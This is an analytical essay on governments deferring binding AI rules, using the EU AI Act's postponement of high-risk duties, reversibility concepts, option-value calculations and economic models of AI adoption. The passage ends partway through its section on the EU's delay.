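# Deferring binding rules on advanced AI: whether the delay can be reversed

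## What it means to put off a rule and keep the choice open

In July 2026 the European Union postponed some of the most demanding duties in the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence it had adopted two years earlier. Suppliers and users of many "high-risk" systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The amendment took effect six days before the old deadline.

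Governments often put off binding rules on AI and tend to present the delay as temporary. This raises two questions besides whether the rule is a good one. If the rule turns out to be needed, can anyone still end the delay in time for the rule to matter? And who is accountable for what happens until then?

### What counts as a deferral

A deferral is a decision by a legislature, government or agency not to make, apply or enforce a binding rule yet, while leaving open that it may do so later. A parliament that votes down a licensing law for AI developers has rejected the rule rather than deferred it, because it has left no question pending, even though it may later change its mind. Repeal also differs from deferral, because it removes a rule that already existed, and whoever wants the rule back must start again.

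Non-enforcement is harder to classify. An agency that announces a year without fines has deferred enforcement, but if it never opens a case because it lacks staff or interest, it has made no decision that anyone could revisit. The line between deferring a rule and rejecting it is also unclear in practice, because officials who renew a deferral often enough have in effect decided against the rule without ever having to defend that decision.

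How firmly a rule binds depends on its legal form. A bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it, and many bills die first: Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes, lapsed in January 2025. A bill that passes becomes a statute, and changing it normally takes another statute. An agency rule also binds, but officials write it under powers granted by statute. The US Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a draft of such a rule and take public comments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads existing law, among the exceptions. Guidance is only advice, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence, and the agency can withdraw it.

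Measures that governments can adopt quickly are often easy to undo. *Between Niti and Nyaya* compares ways of giving people recourse against automated decisions and finds that administrative measures are fast but revocable, while statutes are slower and more durable. Winter and Bullock (2026) give an American example in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments to regulate AI before they need to. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report safety test results to the government, but officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Statutes can be changed too. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) expected the AI Act to be difficult to amend, but European legislators amended it within two years in order to delay it.

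### Four instruments and their defaults

Most deferrals use one of four instruments, or a mixture of them.

- A later application date. The law exists, but people need not obey its duties until a stated day, as with the European high-risk rules and December 2027.
- A moratorium with a sunset clause. A legislature bans the making or enforcing of certain rules, and the ban ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A national parliament might, for instance, forbid regional governments to regulate chatbots for five years.
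- Interim guidance. Officials publish advice that binds nobody while binding rules are absent or unfinished, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework.
- A conditional commitment, also called an if-then commitment. A company or regulator undertakes to act when a stated trigger occurs. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

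In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, the law professor Gary Marchant defends non-binding "soft law". Adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, he calls soft law perhaps the worst form of governance except for all the others. The trigger that brings a deferred rule into force need not concern the technology itself. The European Commission first proposed that the duties for high-risk AI systems should start some time after the technical standards for them were ready. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that the Commission added a backstop date, so that the duties for stand-alone systems would start by 2 December 2027 even if the standards were not ready.

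These instruments differ most in their default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. If a rule's application date is postponed, its duties apply from the new date even if parliament is deadlocked and ministers have lost interest. If a minister has only promised to legislate "when the time is right", no rule takes effect until parliament passes one. That requires a bill, a new majority and time in the parliamentary calendar, and those who prefer the delay can prolong it by preventing any one of these.

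A moratorium falls between the two. The ban ends on its sunset date, but this restores only the power to regulate. Unless a rule already existed under the ban, someone still has to write one and get it passed. Guidance may have no end date. A conditional commitment depends on who checks for the trigger and how thoroughly. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that a model may seem to lack a dangerous capability in testing, then show it when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools.

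Drafters can specify in a few words whether a measure continues or ends by default. In the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, EU legislators gave the Commission a five-year power to adopt certain detailed rules. The power renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before the period ends. Under a sunset clause, the power would have ended unless legislators acted to extend it. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of rules in the neighbouring field of misinformation, found sunset clauses and compulsory reviews uncommon except in measures from the COVID-19 period.

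Even with a favourable default, legislators who have moved a date once can move it again. But they have to do it openly, and those who want more delay have to find a majority.

### Three kinds of reversibility

A deferral is legally reversible if someone still has the power to impose the rule. Defenders of a deferral often point out that the government keeps its powers, and this is the easiest kind of reversibility to establish because anyone can look up whether it does. Practical reversibility is more demanding, since it exists only if a rule imposed later would still reach the systems and harms it was meant to cover. A deferral is politically reversible if those who would have to act to end it are likely to do so.

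Suppose a country has 200 hospitals, ten of which use an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The health minister could require independent testing of these systems but chooses to wait four years before deciding. By then 180 hospitals use one. Those hospitals have laid off the nurses who used to rank patients and signed ten-year contracts with two suppliers. No testing laboratory has opened, because without a rule it would have had no customers.

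The minister can still sign the rule that afternoon. But ministry lawyers fear compensation claims and advise exempting systems already in use (grandfathering), so the rule would cover only the twenty hospitals that have not yet bought one. The minister is also unlikely to sign. Suppliers and hospital directors object, the finance ministry has spent the savings, and most patients whom the system ranked wrongly do not know it. This deferral passes the legal test because the law has not changed, but it fails the practical and political ones.

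For a similar reason, Molk and Rowell (2016), in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, object to picturing regulation as a switch that is either on or off. In their example, a regulator considers requiring pollution monitors on smokestacks. At first the monitors cost 9 units and bring benefits worth 10, so requiring them is worthwhile. Ten years later, with the equipment installed, keeping the requirement costs 2 and brings benefits of only 1, so a second regulator drops it. Five years after that, reinstating it would cost 4 and bring benefits of 6. The policy is the same each time, but its costs and benefits change, partly because of what the earlier regulators did.

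These cases concern a rule that returns after repeal, so the numbers do not apply to a technology that has never had one. In the smokestack case, the old rule left useful equipment behind, while four years without a rule left the hospitals with long contracts and no laboratory. Later regulators of AI would likewise inherit an industry that earlier decisions helped to shape. They would also have better information, and the main attraction of waiting is the value of being able to use that information when deciding, known as option value.

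Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but they argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. If governments start this work only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. On this view, a government that defers a rule without preparing to apply it gives up more of its ability to respond later than one that prepares during the delay.

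### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem, as scholars of technology call it, is that technology changes faster than law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up, not just the slowness of particular parliaments. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Had it become law, its threshold would have been out of date within months, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Correcting the figure would have taken a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much sooner.

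The Collingridge dilemma is an older problem, set out in 1980 by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In one respect this dilemma is worse, because faster lawmaking alone would not solve it. In the early years, a parliament would still not know what to legislate against.

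Technologies become expensive to control because they get entrenched. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists market dominance, infrastructure that is hard to replace and institutional routine as the usual mechanisms. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. In case studies ranging from nuclear power to high-rise building, he linked slow and expensive correction to long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI fits this description only in part. Its data centres do, but a developer can alter or withdraw a model on its own servers far more quickly than anyone can rebuild a power station. However, a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download.

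Entrenchment also affects politics. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how constituencies form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it. It divides the capacity to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Because legal authority is only one of these, a government can keep all its powers and still be unable to act.

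The article also shows that the dilemma can be overcome. Industrial countries brought much air and water pollution under control and made flying very safe. It helped that pollution caused harm in familiar ways even when the machines were new, so regulators who let millions of dirty cars onto the roads could clean them up afterwards. With AI, though, catching up late counts as success only if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. The article places "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and that description fits general-purpose AI well. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good early, when information is poor, and may achieve little by the time it improves.

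*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the idea that rapid technological change calls for rapid lawmaking, and a writer for Lawfare considers premature regulation more damaging than continued study because legal mistakes are hard to correct. This is a serious argument against acting early, but it also weakens the case for some kinds of delay. A moratorium is also a law, so if legislators are slow to correct their mistakes, they may be just as slow to lift a moratorium that turns out to be one.

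### Accountability for a delay

While a deferral lasts, the risk falls largely on people who did not choose it, such as job applicants and emergency patients. Accountability therefore requires a named decision-maker, published reasons, a date or trigger that ends the delay, and someone with the power to challenge it. The European postponement appears to meet at least part of this standard, since the amending regulation gives the new dates and the reasons for them, chiefly that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late.

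*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks for something similar from AI developers and from those who fund, regulate or deploy their systems: an identifiable person who is responsible for the decision, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. Requiring a single person fits a minister or agency head better than a parliament, where hundreds of members decide together. For a parliament, the nearest equivalents are probably the politician who proposed the delay and the record of who voted for it.

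They also separate answerability from accountability. A record of who decided, and why, provides answerability. Accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. If a government publishes careful reasons for a delay but no court, legislature or regulator can change or overturn it, the government is answerable in this sense but not accountable.

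The outcome is a poor basis for judging such decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers check instead whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Genus and Stirling find a related idea in Collingridge, who based accountability on qualities that people can observe now, such as openness and reversibility, rather than on forecasts of what a technology will do. By that measure, a well-explained delay may be defensible even if it turned out badly, but the fact that nothing went wrong does not justify an unexplained one.

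### Six questions for any deferral

Deferrals take such different forms that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the government put off: making a rule, applying it or enforcing it?
2. Who decided, and what reasons did they publish?
3. Until what date or event does the delay last?
4. What happens if nobody acts?
5. What changed in the meantime, in the technology, the market and the politics?
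6. How did the deferral end, if it has ended?

A reader can often settle most of these questions on the day of the decision, from the text of a law or an announcement. Finding out what changed during the delay takes evidence of how many systems came into use, how many of them a late rule would exempt, and who had come to depend on them. If a rule applies on the promised day but exempts everything already on the market, the deferral has legally ended, but the rule may still miss most of the systems that prompted it.

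## The argument for waiting and the conditions it needs

The usual argument for deferring a rule on AI is based on an idea from finance. A company holds a "real option" when it has the right, but no obligation, to make an investment later, and that right is worth something whenever the future is uncertain. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, extends the idea to government. Legislators with an AI bill before them can pass it now or keep the option of passing it later, when they know more. Passing it uses up the option, so the bill's benefits have to exceed its costs by enough to make up for the flexibility that legislators lose.

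### Four premises

The argument for waiting holds only if rules are costly and hard to undo, knowledge will improve, waiting does limited harm, and the government can still make rules later.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that statutes are "sticky", or hard to undo. In their account, companies reorganise their business around a new law, the people who handle compliance come to support keeping it, and inertia keeps it in place even if it was poorly drafted. Their example is a Californian flammability rule for furniture fabric that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers used flame-retardant chemicals, some potentially toxic, and the harm to health became clear only later.

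Knowledge about AI will almost certainly improve, but someone has to collect it. Dickinson and Frazier expect lawsuits to reveal facts about failures that no lawmaker could have foreseen. That works when victims know what happened to them. A cyclist hit by a driverless car can sue, but a job applicant ranked last by a screening system may never learn of any grounds to sue.

On the harm done by waiting, Rinehart points out that AI is far from lawless. At the federal level alone, the United States has more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. But that count includes voluntary standards as well as binding rules, and even this many documents may leave a particular harm uncovered.

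The premise that the government can still act later is in tension with the claim that laws are hard to repeal, because the same obstacles usually make new laws hard to pass. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Defenders of waiting might answer that a visible disaster can produce a majority within weeks, while nothing comparable prompts legislators to repeal a law that is merely wasteful. That is often true, but it means that waiting relies on a disaster to get a law passed.

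### What waiting costs in a simple case

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a technology does 100 units of harm a year and a 70% chance that it does none. A rule would stop the harm completely but impose a burden of 20 units a year. Everyone learns after one year whether the technology is harmful, and the example covers only two years.

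| Policy | First year | Second year | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 30% × 100 = 30 | 30% × 100 = 30 | 60 |
| Permanent rule now | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Wait, then regulate if the technology is harmful | 30% × 100 = 30 | 30% × 20 = 6 | 36 |
| Rule now, repealed if the technology is harmless | 20 | 30% × 20 = 6 | 26 |
| Wait, but half the harm escapes the later rule | 30% × 100 = 30 | 30% × (20 + 50) = 21 | 51 |

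In the first year, waiting is worse than the permanent rule by 10, because people bear an expected harm of 30 instead of a compliance cost of 20. In the second year it saves 14, because there is a 70% chance that the rule isn't needed. The net gain of 4 is the option value of waiting.

This advantage comes from comparing waiting with a rule that nobody can repeal. A repealable rule leaves the government just as free in the second year and costs less in the first. When the government can reverse either choice, option value no longer favours delay, and the choice depends only on the first year. Waiting is then better if the chance of harm is below 20%, because the expected harm is smaller than the cost of the rule. At 10%, for instance, waiting costs 12, a repealable rule 22 and a permanent one 40.

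At 30%, waiting leaves little room for error. If grandfathering lets a share *s* of the harm escape the later rule, the expected cost of waiting becomes 36 + 30*s*, which exceeds 40 once *s* is above about 13%. If half the harm escapes, its expected cost is 51, and even a permanent rule would have been the better choice.

The later rule may also fail to pass. Let *q* be the chance that the legislature adopts it once the harm is known. If the technology is harmful, the second-year loss is 20 with probability *q* and 100 otherwise, for an average of 100 − 80*q*. The expected total loss from waiting is 30 + 0.3 × (100 − 80*q*), or 60 − 24*q*. Waiting beats the permanent rule only if *q* is above 20/24, or about 83%. If *q* is 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 48.

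The case for waiting is stronger over a longer period, because a needless permanent rule then wastes money for longer. Over ten years, the chance of passage needed to justify waiting falls to about 46%, assuming the legislature acts after the first year or not at all. But a government that acts now may later repeal the rule. If legislators are as likely to repeal a needless rule as to pass a needed one, acting now costs less in this example over both two years and ten. Waiting is therefore justified at these odds only if repeal is harder than passage, and general remarks about slow legislatures do not establish that.

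The example also assumes that everyone learns the truth whether or not the rule is in force. If the rule prevents the technology from being used, and the harm can only be discovered through use, the government never learns whether it could safely repeal the rule. The repealable rule then costs 40 instead of 26, which is again 4 more than waiting.

### How knowledge arrives

Economists who have modelled the regulation of AI differ mainly over this last point. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge comes with time alone. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance, μ, that a "disaster" will one day show the new technology to be harmful, and a sector already using it may then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society a little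 more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the technology only when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck with it after a disaster.

Here λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the discounted total over all future years. Under this condition adoption is gradual, because sectors where the damage would be small adopt the technology first and the rest follow as μ falls.

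In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster then reduce μ only to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the potential damage grows with its capabilities, and a short delay matters little when the future gains are so large. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the real values of these parameters are hugely uncertain, so these timelines are only illustrative. They also say they assumed, mostly for simplicity, that learning does not depend on adoption.

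That assumption turns out to matter a great deal. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms surface only when people use the technology. In this two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the likelier the planner is to discover a harm that exists. If the planner can also reverse adoption, full use at the start is worthwhile whenever

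*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* > 0,

where *b* is the benefit of use in each period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. With the figures from the invented example (*b* = 20, *d* = 100, μ = 30%, δ = 1), the sum is 20 − 30 + 14 = 4. This is the same 4 by which waiting beat the permanent rule. The planner accepts an expected loss of 10 in the first period to learn whether the technology is safe to keep.

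When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn more about AI can slow adoption or speed it up, depending on the planner's starting beliefs. An optimist, who would have adopted AI anyway, has reason to slow down and watch for bad news. A moderate pessimist, who would otherwise not have adopted it, may allow some early use to learn from it. Learning in the lab never speeds up adoption, because it doesn't require anyone to use the technology.

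Which kind of learning applies probably depends on the use. Gans observes that laboratory testing works where the process being studied is the same outside the laboratory, as with medicines or building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response. A test might show that generative AI makes school assessment harder and could discourage students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

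Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, seek a middle course. Their regulator first decides whether a system is safe enough for immediate release. If not, the regulator lets a limited number of people use it, then either approves full release or orders its withdrawal. A test with more users is more likely to be informative, but it also exposes more people to harm. The UK Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox" of this type for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators now have one.

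According to the paper, making developers pay for damage is not enough. If developers and society agreed about the risk, a charge equal to the harm done would lead developers to the right decision. But developers tend to be more optimistic, so they expect to pay for less harm than society expects, and they release too much too soon. Limited liability makes this worse because a company cannot pay more than it has. A regulator could instead set the charge in advance, but the right amount depends on what the developer privately believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower it. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator can set it without knowing those beliefs. However, the two-stage policy assumes that a first-period release can be undone, which is doubtful for a model that anyone can download.

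Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by use and by waiting. In their model, a firm can scale a technology up but never down, and it gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit". At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows so far, and forbids the firm to go further. Below the cap, the firm chooses its own scale and pays nothing. The cap rises quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on new evidence.

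The regulator does not need to know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. If a firm inclined to rush still stays below the cap, it has a reason to be careful, and society benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never comes to prefer a different policy that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Other robust policies require the regulator to be bound in advance to follow through.

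This matters for deferral because a promise to regulate later is worth little if the people in office by then don't want to keep it. But the model assumes a regulator that always shares society's goals and is never voted out or lobbied, so the theorem rules out one reason for breaking the promise but not the political ones.

### Delaying a technology and delaying a rule

People who cite this research in favour of waiting need to say whether they mean delaying the technology or delaying the rules. The models are mostly about how fast a technology should spread, and in each of them the regulator or planner can hold it back from the first day. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend slow adoption, which firms would not choose because they bear only part of the damage. Their argument therefore supports regulating early, and they suggest taxes on use, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk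 has fallen.

Governments usually need a rule to delay a technology, and the technology usually spreads if they put off the rule. Rinehart treats passing a law as the step that is hard to reverse, while Acemoglu and Lensman treat adopting the technology as that step. Both can be right, so a government has to ask which is harder to reverse in each case.

None of the four models includes a parliament that might fail to pass or repeal a law. Gans's model comes closest to supporting a delayed rule, because early use can reveal harm sooner. But the planner in that model cuts use to zero as soon as harm appears, so a government relying on this result needs a way to notice harm and the power to act on it immediately. Gans therefore recommends investing in advance in ways to limit damage, including institutions that let policymakers react faster, and describes this spending as a form of insurance.

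### Waiting and relying on existing law

Some defenders of waiting see no need for this insurance, or fear what governments would do with it. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies without asking first. As Winter and Bullock describe this view, government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. *Law Proofing the Future*, by Gregory Dickinson, supports similar restraint, arguing that regulators cannot gather the scattered and changing information that good AI rules would require. It also argues that large technology companies would have the strongest incentive to shape those rules, and could end up with laws that keep smaller competitors out.

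Dickinson and Frazier would rely instead on the common law, which judges develop case by case. A court can ask whether a chatbot's maker culpably published a damaging falsehood, or whether a driverless car had a design defect, even if no statute mentions chatbots or driverless cars. Standards such as "reasonable care" can be applied to new facts, and each case adds information. Dickinson and Frazier acknowledge the objection that courts are slow, but answer that slowness can be an advantage when the alternative is to lock in a mistake. They accept narrow, temporary statutes where a new kind of risk leaves a real gap in the law.

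This is a reasonable plan for harms that are visible, moderate and traceable to someone who can pay. It is much weaker for other harms. Lawsuits make developers pay after the damage is done, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that such payments fail to restrain developers who underestimate the risk or could not cover the loss. Courts can also do little for a plaintiff who does not know which system caused the injury.

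Rinehart says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but the post proposes no new way to detect them. Dickinson and Frazier warn that audits and disclosures give only an appearance of oversight if the government lacks experts to assess them. They propose a "sunrise clause", which keeps a law from taking effect until the responsible agency is ready. But unless the clause also sets a date when the law takes effect regardless, opponents can block the law indefinitely by refusing to fund the agency.

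### Preparing to regulate: radical optionality

The call by Winter and Bullock to prepare during the delay, in their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, rests on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that "transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring or how best to govern them.
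3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They do not try to prove the first assumption, and concede their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled. They support the third by comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy bombs, however strong the case against overregulating nuclear power stations. The fourth assumption separates them from other defenders of waiting.

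"Radical" refers to how much governments should spend. Given the stakes, Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. The only downside that worries them is harm to innovation, and they chose measures they expect to cause almost none.

Several of these measures would give the government better information. Transparency rules make developers publish their safety policies, while reporting rules make them send more sensitive details to an agency in confidence. Winter and Bullock describe the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule as very light, estimating that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Independent audits would come later, to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

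Whistleblower protection would cover what reports leave out. California's law on advanced AI protects disclosures about catastrophic risks only when they come from employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect any disclosure to the authorities of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock show why it matters to cover legal conduct with the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model to the public without warning could have done serious harm, but would probably have been legal.

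They also want governments to test the most advanced models themselves and to pay for independent testers. In the United States, the first step would be to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, in statute and give it more money and a wider remit. Its British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much funding. Hiring is harder, because private employers can pay many times a government salary. One proposal is a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call up in an emergency. Other measures would help companies protect their models from theft, since no later rule can restrain a foreign government that has already copied one.

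Finally, the law should be easy to adjust. Legislators would let an agency define which models count as "frontier" (the most capable ones), and some duties could be if-then commitments. By the same reasoning, the essay recommends postponing federal preemption of state AI laws until Congress has decided what should replace them.

In the invented example, suppose these measures raise the chance of passing a needed rule from 50% to 90%. The expected cost of waiting then falls from 48 to 38.4, so a government that has already decided to wait should be willing to spend up to 9.6 on preparation, almost half of what the rule would cost in a year. Better testing may also show sooner whether the rule is needed, and a prepared agency may be able to regulate more systems before they become too entrenched.

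But several of the measures are themselves binding rules that a legislature has to pass. Grassley's bill had not become law when the essay appeared. According to Winter and Bullock, a Senate proposal for federal testing of advanced AI had no serious chance of passing, even though industry, civil society and the Trump administration all say they favour more testing. If Congress cannot pass light measures that almost everyone supports, it is hard to be confident that it would pass heavy ones that industry opposes.

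### Objections to building capacity

Libertarian critics worry that a government given new regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that they cannot rule this out, but reply that reporting duties and testing staff offer little scope for abuse and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. In a shorter restatement of the argument, Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit too, because a competent agency is more likely to respond with targeted rules if the public suddenly demands regulation.

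Another objection to delegation is that voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures, even though agencies can change rules faster. The US Supreme Court has also limited how much authority Congress may delegate. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the trade-off between speed and democratic control, but they think an unprepared government might resort to something even less democratic, such as a secret crash programme in which the state takes over AI development. Delegation may also be slower than they hope. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how procedural demands have made American agencies reluctant to write or update rules, so an agency's definition of a frontier model could go out of date much as a statutory one would.

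The most serious worry is that governments will use their new capacity to punish opponents or entrench themselves. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a company that had taken a lawful position in contract talks. They acknowledge that a government would want broader powers in a real emergency. The measures they recommend would help officials recognise a dangerous system, but most would not authorise anyone to stop it.

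Others hold that private bodies could do most of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to supervise companies. Winter and Bullock welcome such schemes but point out that a capable public office would still have to license the regulators and remove bad ones. Companies can also agree on safety standards among themselves, but the group has no legal power over a member that breaks them.

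A reader commenting on Bullock's article pointed out the difficulty of deciding when to use the option to regulate, and the replies don't resolve it. The article says governments should regulate when the need becomes clear, but it sets no date or threshold and doesn't name who decides. People who disagree about the risk today will probably disagree about whether the need has become clear. Without a trigger or a deadline, a government could follow the whole programme, learn a great deal and still put off the decision indefinitely.

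### Strict rules and temporary rules

Those who want strict rules now deny that waiting does only limited harm. In a 2023 open letter, many prominent people asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Others favour licences like those for new medicines, which would require a developer to prove a system safe first. Many supporters of strict rules appeal to the precautionary principle. Its strictest form forbids any activity that might endanger the public until someone shows that it does not. A more careful version applies only to catastrophes, and holds that even a small chance of losing everything outweighs a large chance of a limited gain.

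Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, so the possible gains may be as vast as the losses. They also doubt that legislators can foresee what they are regulating. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. These are good arguments against a ban by one country or a detailed code written in advance. They are weaker against a requirement to test a system on a limited group before full release. Such a requirement is close to licensing, and Guerreiro and colleagues found it to be the best policy.

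Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 letter was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and people had learned a lot from building them. The knowledge gained is strong evidence for learning by doing. The lack of harm is weaker evidence, because harm would probably not have occurred even if the chance of it had been one in ten.

However, strict rules need not be permanent. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat regulation itself as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution and stay willing to reopen their decisions. A sunset clause would build that reopening into the law. In the invented example, suppose a rule starts now and expires after one year unless the legislature renews it. If renewal is as likely as passing a new rule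 would have been, the expected cost is 20 + 0.3 × (100 − 80*q*), or 50 − 24*q*. That is 10 less than the expected cost of waiting, for any value of *q*.

The result depends on the high chance of harm in the example and on a rule that lets people keep learning while it is in force. It also depends on legislators being willing to write a law that expires and to review the evidence when it does. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses for any AI statute but doubt that American politicians will adopt them, because voters reward visible action more than patient review.

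## The European Union's delay of its rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages to give companies time to prepare. Bans on the most harmful uses began to apply in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but legislators have since postponed both dates.

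The law already existed, so these duties would have started on time if nobody had acted. Delaying them required a majority in both the European Parliament and the Council before 2 August 2026, which supporters of a delay won without much difficulty.

### What makes a system high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of how it is used, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses. According to the European Parliament's March 2026 press release *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, they include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The list covers programs that rank job applicants and programs that estimate whether a person will repay a loan. EU officials call systems with Annex III uses "stand-alone" systems.

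A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product. Annex I lists EU safety laws for goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. AI in one of these products is high-risk if the product's safety depends on it and an outside body has to check the product before sale. Software that stops a lift when something blocks the doors would qualify, but software that only makes the lift more efficient would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

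Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, decides whether the exception applies. The provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a shorter form. Without it, outsiders would have had no easy way to see which companies had used the exception.

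Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must identify and reduce its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and ensure that people can oversee the system in use. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. A conformity assessment then establishes whether it meets these requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometrics can involve an outside assessor, so the maker of a hiring tool does its own assessment. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, as must anyone who uses one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices.

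### Late standards and a late proposal

The Act states most of these requirements in general terms. For example, it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or which tests for bias are good enough. Harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply these details. Providers don't have to follow the standards, but the law presumes that a system built to them complies. Without them, each provider has to guess what an inspector will accept.

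By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule, and many governments were late in designating the national authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess products. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a proposal dated 19 November 2025, the European Commission argued that keeping the original dates under these conditions would significantly raise the cost of compliance.

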